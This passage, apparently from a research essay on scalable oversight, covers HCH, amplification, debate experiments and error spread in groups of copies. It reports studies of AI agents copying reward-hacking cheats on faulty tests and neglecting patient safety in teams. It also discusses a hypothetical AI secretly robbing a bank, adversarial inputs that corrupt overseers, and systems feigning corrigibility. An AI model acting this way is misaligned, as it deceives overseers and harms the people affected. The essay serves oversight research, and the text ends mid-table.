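A group that only found and copied its best member would do no better than this, so the discussion itself probably contributed something. The comparison is rough because the 10% is an average from other studies. Mercier and Sperber also cite several studies in which groups did better than their best member, often because different people were right about different parts.

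Research on groups has had very mixed results across tasks, and the large gains are on puzzles whose answer one person can demonstrate to the rest. When everyone in a group already agrees, discussion tends to strengthen their shared opinion, because each member hears new arguments for it and none against. The claim about evolution is also harder to establish than the observation that people reason better when challenged, but oversight depends only on that observation.

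On this account, H's job in an amplification scheme is difficult because she has to think of subquestions alone and may choose ones that support her first impression. Asking more copies the same question won't fix this. Five identical copies given the Wason puzzle in the same words all succeed or all fail, so their chance of success stays at 10%. Such a group also becomes more confident through agreement.

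Copies do better when H gives them opposing roles. The mock jurors needed no special knowledge to attack a verdict that wasn't theirs, and a copy told to attack H's answer could probably do the same. One defender of HCH suggests sending a hard question, unchanged, to whole communities of copies, where some teams would try different approaches and others would criticise or summarise their work. This would restore much of the criticism that a lone thinker lacks, although every critic would share H's blind spots. The proposal also needs strong HCH, in which H can go back to the same helper.

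A written list of objections is a weaker substitute because it can't respond when H misunderstands an objection or gives a feeble reply. AI debaters can, and debate also gives the human the task that people seem to do best, which is evaluating arguments they didn't produce. But Mercier and Sperber's evidence suggests that this skill depends on having a stake in the conclusion. In one of their examples, students who heard arguments for a new final exam were much more influenced by strong arguments than by weak ones if they would have to take the exam. A paid judge who will never use the transit system under discussion has less reason to listen so closely.

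### Are other people part of the thinking?

If people depend on others this much, H alone at a terminal may be only part of a thinker. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking can extend outside the body. They said that when something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside a head, that thing is part of the thinking. On this view, someone who works out a long sum on paper is thinking partly with the paper.

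In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa accept that being inside the skull is not what makes a process cognitive. But they object that supporters of extended cognition infer that something is part of the thinking from how closely a brain interacts with it, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, but the bending does not extend into the room.

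They also offer a positive test for cognition, which they suppose works on representations of the kind found in thoughts. Thoughts have meaning without anyone assigning it, whereas marks on paper mean something only because people use them that way. For now, this means that cognition happens in brains, so the test rules out the paper but not a colleague, who also has a brain. It therefore leaves open whether two people in conversation think separately or together.

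Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends embedded cognition, a more modest view which holds that thinking depends heavily on things outside the body but does not include them. Similarly, understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, even though that economy was not part of the invasion. If embedded and extended cognition explain the same findings, Rupert prefers the one that changes less of what we already believe. He leaves aside groups such as the crew that navigates a large ship, because he thinks it is unclear whether groups have mental states at all.

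Collins goes much further than Clark and Chalmers and treats each brain as a small part of a network of everyone who speaks the same language. But he insists that people and tools play unequal parts in it. When something went wrong between him and his computer, he was always the one who had to repair it. Clark agreed that the parts are unequal and thought his own view could allow for this.

Rupert discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which some elderly people manage well at home but not in an institution, because their homes are full of landmarks and reminders that keep their habits going. Dennett says that moving them separates them from parts of their minds. Someone who prefers embedded cognition would say that they have lost a support. Oversight hardly depends on who is right, because on either view they cope less well after the move, and the way to find out how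 much less is to watch them.

Embedded cognition alone is enough to cause concern about H. In another of Rupert's examples, a man who wants to speak to his friend doesn't keep a detailed picture of the room in his head. He knows that his friend is the only other person there, so he just looks for something that moves. If much of thinking works like this, people keep less in their heads than they appear to. An engineer may seem to remember every risk in a project when she actually relies on a colleague to bring up the budget. If developers use her as H, she will work without that colleague and may not notice that she has overlooked the budget.

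The dispute could affect where training data should come from. If some judgements really belong to a group, a perfect model of one member would not be a model of whoever made the judgement, so the data would have to come from the group. But developers would reach the same conclusion if they found that the engineer's answers got much worse without her colleague.

### Values and the company people keep

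Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, so it doesn't cover whether people should defer to others about what is worth wanting. Christiano believes people need one another for this as well. In his view, the kinds of moral change we know and trust involve many people who talk, gradually refine their norms and raise new generations. He also thinks contact with others helps people become who they want to be and stay sane.

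This claim has the weakest evidence of the three. It rests mostly on general observations about history and social life, and no experiment discussed so far has tested what isolation does to a person's values. Fifteen minutes alone is unlikely to change them much, since H arrives with values formed over decades among other people. Because every copy starts from the same state, she can't become bitter or eccentric over a million episodes, but she also can't grow wiser. The group's goal could still drift through the notes that copies leave for one another, if each H accepts a small change to it.

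The conditions of the work may be a bigger problem than its length. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai points out that machine learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and sees no reason to think that human values are different. Even a well-meaning AI system could accidentally damage people's values by putting them in situations where those values stop working properly. Answering a machine-generated question alone at a terminal, without knowing its purpose, is rather unlike the situations in which people learned to tell right from wrong.

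For longer episodes, solitude is a concern. A community of copies, which Christiano suggested for the simulated person in the 2012 scheme, would help only partly. Copies all had the same upbringing, so they would keep one another's habits steady without correcting them. One writer on such schemes concludes that people should settle questions of value now and leave technical problems to their simulated successors, because we understand the pressures on us today better than those a simulated person would face, and we agree more with our present values than with whatever that person might come to value. This advice assumes that present values are good enough to settle on.

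H can learn from books about many moral traditions, the arguments for them, and what other people care about. But unlike people, books can't be hurt by her decision or refuse to go along with it. AI debaters could speak up for people the judge has forgotten, such as passengers who use wheelchairs, which might help a lot with a particular decision. However, they would do it to win, so they are a poor replacement for people whose good opinion she values over many years.

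Talking with other people doesn't always keep someone's judgement sound either. Dai describes people close to them who became certain that an American election had been stolen, though these people had plenty of others to talk to. One of them feared for Dai's life because of a Covid vaccine.

### Christiano and Dai on collective deliberation

Christiano sees aligning AI with people's intentions as one step towards the larger goal of decoupling deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that competition will speed up as AI systems take part in it, and that people will end up with whatever values help them win.

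Christiano proposes that two rivals, Alice and Bob, let AI systems compete for them and keep them safe while they work out what they want at their own pace. Later they can tell the systems how to use whatever influence the systems have gained. Alice and Bob could instead stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but this would be very hard to arrange, because even ordinary economic growth could give one of them an advantage.

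Under this plan, each H only has to help make AI systems that do as people ask, and people can work out what is good afterwards, as a society. The plan is therefore a good answer to the objection that oversight must fail because people develop their values with others. It doesn't answer that objection if developers treat HCH as the definition of a person's enlightened judgement, since HCH would then have to do the deliberating itself.

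Christiano admits that persuasion makes the separation difficult. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't, but every conversation gives them a chance to mislead each other. They could think separately for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and either might have become hostile by the time they met again. He expects this to be messy and has no clean solution.

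Dai pressed Christiano on how an AI assistant could tell an honest conversation about morality from one designed to convert someone. Christiano first considered the case of one person. Let X be the judgement the person would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the judgement they actually reach, and X″ the assistant's best guess at X. Suppose someone sends the person a message intended to distort X′. If the assistant knows everything the sender knows, it can allow for the distortion, so the sender can't move X″ in a predictable direction.

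Christiano acknowledged that this is too simple. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, and he thought it was probably more accurate to see it as something people do together. The assistant must then also learn from what other people think, and a manipulator may know things about those people that the assistant doesn't. He concluded that the trouble arises when the right answer depends on things that other people know but the person and their assistant don't, which, on Hardwig's account, is true of most answers.

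Dai also worried about the defences. If each person's assistant flagged as suspicious anything an acquaintance said that was out of character, people who had honestly changed their minds might struggle to get others to listen. Moral progress would then depend on the assistants' predictions of what people would say, and if those predictions were wrong, people might no longer trust one another enough to correct them. Christiano answered that people could postpone their moral deliberation until the most dangerous period was over. He was less sure that they would, since they might just keep arguing on the internet.

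The two also disagree about what happens to people who no longer have to compete. Christiano finds the prospect "a bit scary", because competition now limits the influence of communities that reason badly. Dai suspects competition may be the main reason human deliberation has got as far as it has. Today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment, and Dai says they spread through conquest and fear of falling behind. People also adopt beliefs partly to impress others, so without outside pressure their standards might drift as fashions do.

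Dai expected poor deliberation to lose well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to errors that are harder to avoid. He saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck, and Dai conceded that direct evidence would be hard to find. Neither gave a calculation, so their estimates mainly show how much they disagree. Christiano still rated the problem as about as important as AI alignment and thought it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

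A tree of copies is an extreme case of decoupling, because nothing outside it rewards good reasoning or punishes bad reasoning while it works. If Dai is right, a group with no rivalry and plenty of time could still get worse at thinking. Developers could restore some pressure by testing the tree on questions they already know the answers to, but they have few such questions about values.

### A team in place of one person

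The definition of a unit allows H to be several people. One defender of HCH assumes that H would be a team of carefully chosen people with good tools and plenty of data. A team meets several of the objections because its members can have different training and argue with one another, and a member who uses a wheelchair will bring up access to the trains without being asked.

A team needs more working time than one person. The most calls to H that any of the puzzle experiments needed was 24,000. At 15 minutes each, these would take one person about three working years, and a team of five about 15 person-years in total. The team would also get less done per minute. If one person speaks at a time, each of the five has three minutes, hardly enough to explain anything the others don't already know. A longer meeting would help, but every extra minute would take a minute of all five people's time.

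Developers also have to decide whether the model should learn to predict the team's final answer or to reproduce the discussion that improved it. If the model predicts only the answer, its output doesn't show the discussion. Reproducing the discussion means predicting five people and how they affect one another.

Then the members have to agree on something, and a majority vote can go wrong when the team splits up its question. Suppose an AI system is fit for release only if its safety tests were sound and it passed them. Three members vote as follows:

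| Member | Were the tests sound? | Did it pass? | Is it fit for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the team votes on each part and the majority answers are combined, the result is to release the system, but if the team votes on the whole question, the result is not to release it. This happens even though every member is consistent and no context is missing. The team could avoid the contradiction by discussing the case until they agree, but that takes time, and the member who gives way may have been right. They could also report the disagreement, but then the next person in the tree would have to deal with it.

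One defender was fairly confident that a good team, given a couple of weeks and the help of HCH, could fix every problem critics had raised so far. A critic replied that answering each new problem with "the humans can deal with it" implies a long, unwritten list of things they must get right. Watching the tree at work wouldn't reveal what was missing from the list, because people can't notice that a question is missing unless they already know to ask it. The defender answered that if anyone could write the whole list, there would be little need for H. A team with varied experience will miss less than one person would, but we can't infer from this how much it would still miss.

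### Whose judgement H represents

HCH is defined for a particular person, so developers who choose H also choose whose judgement the system will extend. For many questions the choice makes little difference, because any competent person gives the same answer to 300 × 5019, and on a question of fact, a sensible H mostly reports what experts in her society believe.

Input from other people matters more when the choice is between a cheap transit system and a reliable one. A commuter with a strict employer and a taxpayer who drives to work may agree on every fact and still choose differently. In a tree built from copies of the commuter, the copies will make the commuter's choice at every level, and nobody will object. Their answers will also agree, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that they are correct.

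A single person may not have a definite judgement to extend, either. Dai suspects that people's basic principles leave most moral questions open, and that their actual views depend heavily on their surroundings and on what earns them respect there. If so, H might give different answers after a year in another city. A model of her would preserve the opinions she held in one place and time, including some she held only because her friends did.

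Developers could use many different people as H and compare their answers to see which ones depend on the choice of person, though someone would still have to decide what to do about those. Christiano argues that the way we handle disagreement between people shouldn't depend on which values are easiest to give to an AI system. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't depend on which workers are cheapest to hire. He also observes that two people would find it easier to promise each other fair treatment before they knew which of them would have more power. This is a reason to settle how to choose H early, while few people can tell which choice would favour them.

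## How errors and manipulation spread between units

Suppose developers have chosen an H who is careful, honest and right 99% of the time. They can't infer much from this about a structure that depends on a thousand of her answers.

### A thousand necessary steps

If a task has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that every step goes right is

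0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

or about one in 23,000. The usual remedy is to have several people do each step and take the majority answer. With three people, a step fails only if at least two of them are wrong. The chance of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, and the whole task then succeeds about 74% of the time. With five people per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

Voting corrects errors only if the voters make different mistakes, and copies of one person often make the same ones. Suppose a task requires correct answers to 1,000 questions, and each question has an independent one in 1,000 chance of misleading every copy in the same way, perhaps because it depends on something the person learned wrongly at school. However many copies vote, the task succeeds at most 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of the time.

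| Answers per step | Success if all errors are independent | Success if 1 question in 1,000 also misleads every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 74% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 36% |
| No limit | 100% | 37% |

Voting even increases the error rate on questions that H usually gets wrong. If she has a 60% chance of error, a majority of three independent answers is wrong 65% of the time. The essay *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction by treating a person's answer as a random draw from a range of possible answers. A scheme can overcome the randomness by asking enough times, but if the person is systematically wrong, the scheme has to be safe despite the error.

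These figures assume that one wrong step ruins the task. In real work, someone often notices the mistake later, but the players in Ought's relay passed on a faulty line of code until the game ended.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single language models had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more.

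Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of completing s steps without a mistake is

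(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 99% and a million moves, the chance of finishing without an error is about 34% if the required lead k is 3 and 99% if it is 4. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini made mistakes on fewer than 1 in 100 moves, so Meyerson and colleagues set k at 3, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

Several calls to the model sometimes made the same mistake. When the model wrote more than about 700 tokens, it was wrong around 10% of the time, so the system discarded replies that were too long or had the wrong format. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but without this strict filter it happened on many more. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. If the model had been much more likely to give a particular wrong answer than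 the right one on that move, more votes would only have confirmed the error.

This is strong evidence that a very long chain of self-contained units can be reliable. But every call received a working strategy, and every position had one correct move, so a program could check whether two answers matched. That check would not suit a task like designing a transit system, where two proposals would hardly ever match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues call following a given strategy "execution" and distinguish it from "insight", which includes finding the strategy. They have begun to let models propose and vote on ways to split up large multiplications, with promising early results.

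### Reliability amplification

Christiano considered a similar remedy in 2016, for a more worrying kind of error. He imagined that once in a million days, H might feel an irresistible urge to do harm. If a decision relies on ten such people and any one of them can cause it to fail, delegation makes failure about ten times as likely. A model distilled from the group has the same higher failure rate, and the next round of amplification multiplies it again. At this rate of growth, a failure rate of one in a billion would approach certainty after about nine rounds.

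Reliability amplification is the problem of combining several mostly reliable agents into one that fails less often. In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss what to do and each proposes an action. Each copy then marks the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approval. If each copy goes bad with a small probability ε, the chance that two or more are bad is only about 3ε². But exactly one is bad with probability about 3ε, and if the two good copies can't tell which proposal is bad, the system picks it a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to about ε. The scheme therefore needs good copies to recognise good proposals more often than chance.

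Engineers make computers reliable by similar repetition, but Christiano pointed out that deliberation is harder to repeat. A sum has one right answer, whereas a question about what to do may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies who give good answers can't agree on one of them, the failure rate can't fall below 1%. Plans with many steps cause another problem. Suppose three copies each write the opening of a novel, with different plots in mind. Once they choose an opening, only its author knows where the story is going, and the others can't take over if she fails. The copies would have to discuss and agree on a plan first, which uses up time that each H needs for the problem itself. A bad copy who is much cleverer than the others might also win that discussion.

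Voting therefore reduces ability somewhat, while delegation reduces reliability, so the scheme has to balance the two. If each round of delegation multiplies failures by ten and a round of voting divides them by 100, one round of voting can offset two rounds of delegation. The scheme makes progress as long as the two rounds of delegation add more ability than the vote takes away. Christiano thought such a balance was quite plausible but not certain.

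### Inputs that corrupt whoever reads them

A clever argument that persuades H to sabotage the work will also persuade ten copies of her who read it. Christiano calls such an input an attack. Security amplification is the problem of combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any one member.

His proposed defence is meta-execution, which splits up a text so finely that nobody has to read the attack. He measured the complexity of a question Q by how unlikely a well-meaning person would be to come up with it when asked for a random question:

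k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability that the person produces Q. Suppose the simplest attack on H has complexity k_A. If people can break every harder question into pieces with complexity below k_A, all the pieces are safe to read.

A subquestion is simpler than the original if it could have come from many different questions. "When did this happen?" might be part of asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano estimates that if each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. This missing context makes H's work harder, but it also protects her here.

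In one of Christiano's examples, H malfunctions whenever she sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one person might see a single word and another only the grammar of the sentence, so nobody would read the whole phrase. Someone might still write the phrase by accident, but H can vary her wording at random so that an attacker can't easily cause this.

A misleading argument is harder to split up, because someone has to judge whether its conclusion follows. H could apply a general rule for judging arguments without reading this one, and then review a description of how she applied the rule. But an argument might convince her and still seem convincing when she reviews her reasoning, and at every further level of review. Splitting would never stop such an argument, much as nothing inside HCH would correct a stable but irrational answer. Christiano found it very hard to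 think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much review should count as an attack.

Christiano thought people could test part of this directly. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. He guessed that questions written to find attacks would reveal them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions. At those rates, the ten people could match a test of 100 million random questions in three weeks to five years. He later added that the general approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

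### A bank robbery that nobody intended

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which sets out a long exchange with Christiano, Dai objects that an H who sees only small pieces may be safe from manipulation but unable to recognise harm. H's sense of what people want may suffer when H sees only part of a request, as a translator's work does when she sees only part of a sentence. If people split a request finely enough, the group loses this understanding and takes the request too literally. It also won't notice that the request was ambiguous, because noticing this takes the same understanding.

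In Dai's example, a user asks an AI system to make some money, and the system hacks into a bank without leaving a trace because it hasn't worked out that the user would object. Nobody in the tree behind such a system has to mean any harm. One person may have explained how banks identify their customers, and another may have written a few lines of code, without either knowing what the work was for.

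Christiano replies that this would be a failure of competence. He wants the system to be corrigible, which roughly means that it tries to help its users and keeps them informed and able to correct it. Hacking the bank would be incorrigible if the system hid its actions because it knew the user would otherwise stop it, or if it weakened the usual ways for people to give it feedback. Both failures require the system to do something active, so Christiano thinks developers can avoid them more reliably than they can avoid every misunderstanding. He also expects a competent system to see that robbing a bank is wrong. If it doesn't, the user can still find out and correct it.

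The reply separates two properties that are easy to confuse, but it doesn't fully answer Dai. Someone can correct a secret robbery only if they learn about it, and a system that misunderstands its user may also misjudge what the user needs to be told. Dai said that most people wouldn't call a system aligned if it often made mistakes like this. Christiano conceded that he wasn't optimistic about finding a basic way of reasoning that models users well from the start. He hoped to find one that never works against its users and understands them better as amplification continues.

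Another participant in the exchange was unsure whether any limit on what H sees would keep the system both competent and hard to corrupt. He also suggested that AI researchers could train H to spot ambiguities. Dai answered that if H can't use her natural understanding of people, such training would amount to having her carry out an algorithm by hand, and developers might as well run it on a computer.

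Christiano also told Yudkowsky that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. For example, one H might ask what the user wants, receive a description of the user's values, and then ask which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but together they can produce a system that pursues its description of the user's values even if the description is wrong and the user objects. Christiano would have her ask instead what she should do, given that the description is only her best guess. She also shouldn't ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast without asking about the drawbacks. H therefore has to be sensible and kind, and also understand which kinds of question lead to trouble. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what she should do.

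People often describe his hope that mistakes will stay correctable as a basin of attraction. A nearly corrigible system would help people make it more corrigible, so small flaws would shrink over time. Another image compares such a system to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of balancing on a beam. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this picture. One critic thinks these systems will probably start with flaws, and that nobody has specified the improvement process well enough for it to fix large classes of flaws. Another suspects that many systems would merely appear corrigible until they had a good chance to turn on their overseers.

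### Knowing whatever a computation knows

A group can't correct a flaw it can't recognise. Christiano therefore tried to define when a group knows at least as much as any computation it has to judge. He called this property ascription universality and described his definition as preliminary.

Let C be a computation, such as a program that designs computers, and let A be a group that can study C. We find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. For example, we can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer its beliefs about the rules from its moves.

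Let E_A and E_C be the expectations we ascribe to A and C, and let E be our own. A dominates C if

E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about what A and C believe. In other words, we trust A whatever we learn about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose A says that a bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing and C says 5%. If A dominates C, we go with 20%, because we assume that A has already taken into account everything useful in C's estimate. A is ascription universal if it dominates every computation C when it has access to C and somewhat more computing power.

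If C proposes a computer with a hidden back door that would work, a universal group has to know about the door. This requirement is very demanding, because C might search through millions of programs and choose one that recognises dogs in pictures well, for reasons nobody understands. The program's success is evidence that its internal steps mean something, so the group has to work out what those steps imply about a picture. Christiano was more worried about programs like this, chosen only because they work, than about agents that design new agents by explicit reasoning.

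Christiano thought the safety of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH is universal in this sense, but he didn't prove that it is. The definition also depends on who applies it. A group can be universal by a chemist's standards only if it knows all the chemistry the chemist knows. If developers limit what H may read to protect her from attacks, the group will lack some of the developers' knowledge, so it probably isn't universal by their standards. They could judge it from the viewpoint of someone who knows less, but a commenter asked why anyone should trust that viewpoint. Christiano thought this was probably all right but didn't have a full answer.

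Even the group's own notes can contain a computation that the group needs to understand. Christiano expected that in a large enough group, some ideas would spread because they are good at spreading. He wanted a universal group to know at least as much as whatever emerged from this process.

### AI teams that overlook harm

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because even treating only 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis and sending everyone else home would have cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose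 between safety and money.

In the teams, a manager split the work into eight modules, one for each of eight programmers, who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. It was 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7, but about one point lower with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

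On the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix harm they had noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, though they explained the gap much less clearly for news articles. The result supports Dai's worry about a narrow view and extends it to agents that could open the shared files and run the whole program. These agents often left a problem alone because it lay outside their own module.

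Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document that set out the safety requirements, and one programmer was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. A tree of short units has no one in this position. Ought's "Reflect" command would let H look at the whole tree, but someone would also have to assign her to do so.

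### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. They were told not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. Among agents who worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

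Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

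Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When they posted warnings, that share was 12% after three rounds.

Short memories removed most of the effect of an accepted cheat on later problems. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Short memories gave no protection within one problem, because agents picked up the cheat from the shared record, and a tree of units relies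 on such written work.

Agents may have copied the cheat because its acceptance suggested that cheating was allowed, because the record gave them an example of the only kind of code that would pass, or both. The labels clearly mattered, since adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, so the working example probably mattered too. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the figures don't show how often such a spread would begin in ordinary work.

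### From AI agents to people

Both studies draw on older research about people. Srinivasan and colleagues cite 1968 experiments on bystanders in emergencies and a history of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Vaid cites findings that people break rules more often when they see signs that others have done so. People in a tree could therefore be expected to fail in the same ways.

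Neither study tested people, so the effects may be larger or smaller in human groups. They also vary between models. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while most of the other models tested cheated far more often after seeing one. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they note that developers train agents to follow instructions closely, which may make agents more reluctant than people to step outside their part of a task.

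Voting works better among different people than among AI agents, which Bowkis and colleagues warn may be more likely to share mistakes. But HCH consists of copies of one person, so in this respect it is more like a team of identical AI agents than a committee. Developers would also build any real version mostly from models, so these studies are more direct evidence about it than experiments on people would be. The main difference is that the agents in the studies learned to be useful assistants, whereas a model in H's place would learn to answer as she does. Whether it would copy a cheat might then depend on whether she would, and developers could find out by giving human programmers the same faulty tests and the same record.

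## How well people with little time judge AI answers

The experiments on AI teams don't show how well H herself would do. Her most common job in these schemes is to judge answers, and researchers have tested people at this many times. In these tests, a person spends a few minutes on an answer she could not easily have worked out alone, often with arguments for and against it, and decides whether it is right. The researchers already know the right answer, so they can count how often she judges correctly.

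### Judges who have not read the story

Much of this work uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one of these stories takes 20 minutes, which is more than the 15 minutes H has.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and two possible answers. Depending on the question, workers saw the story alone, the story with short extracts that writers had picked to support each answer, or the story with both the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. In a pilot, limits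 of 60 and 120 seconds led to almost the same accuracy as 90.

In that experiment, neither argument responded to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 32 judges, kept the half who performed better and allowed them five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with extracts alone and 72.2% with extracts, arguments and counter-arguments. When the payment rules encouraged them to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

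The first clear gain came from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which judges could not read the story themselves. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from a university debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A judge could end the session at any time and lost points for every extra round. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates showed them an average of only 3.5% of the story.

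This result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because Michael and colleagues didn't test extracts alone. They showed that an expert is more useful with an opponent, but not that arguments are more useful than well-chosen extracts. The gain from adding an opponent disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters: judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 offered much less evidence than the human debaters and was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Some of the judges' mistakes look avoidable, because in a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could reply.

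A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters could help too. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used another model call to pick the most persuasive. They trained 30 people and kept the best 21 as judges, who read transcripts of up to 900 words in which software marked the genuine quotations. People without help were right 60% of the time, compared with 78% after a consultancy with a lone AI adviser and 88% after a debate. Over the whole project, judges averaged at least nine minutes per verdict. In separate tests with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as lone advisers became more persuasive. This matters because training would make both more persuasive.

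These experiments test the assumption that a unit can be self-contained. Everything the judges knew about the story came from the text they were shown, and with good debaters they scored close to the roughly 90% that people get when they can read the whole story.

### Missing information and missing skill

A judge who hasn't read a story could answer a question about it if she had time to read it, so debaters only have to find the relevant lines and show them to her. Someone judging AlphaGo can already see the whole board but lacks the skill to evaluate its moves. Debaters would have to reduce their disagreement to a step she can judge, and such a step may not exist.

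Verified quotations are also much less useful to a judge who lacks skill. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without their quotation software, a dishonest debater could have invented a story in which the wrong answer was right. But two scientists who disagree about what an experiment implies may both quote its results accurately. Success with stories the judge can't see therefore shows that debaters can search a text for someone who could understand it. It gives much less reason to expect success with someone who couldn't. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both name this as a limit of their work.

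*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate experiments often use judges who lack decisive evidence. It also cites a 2024 study that extended debate to weak judges and stronger AI systems in mathematics, coding and logic, where its advantage over consultancy was smaller.

Two newer experiments with human judges did not use hidden stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with strong opinions about Covid-19, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical. They judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, and spent about 11 minutes on each. The AI debaters could cite scientific sources, so they still had more information than the judges, as well as more expertise.

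Carro, Mester and colleagues removed the hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 participants were split across five versions of the experiment, and each judged one case.

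| Study | What judges lacked | Without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
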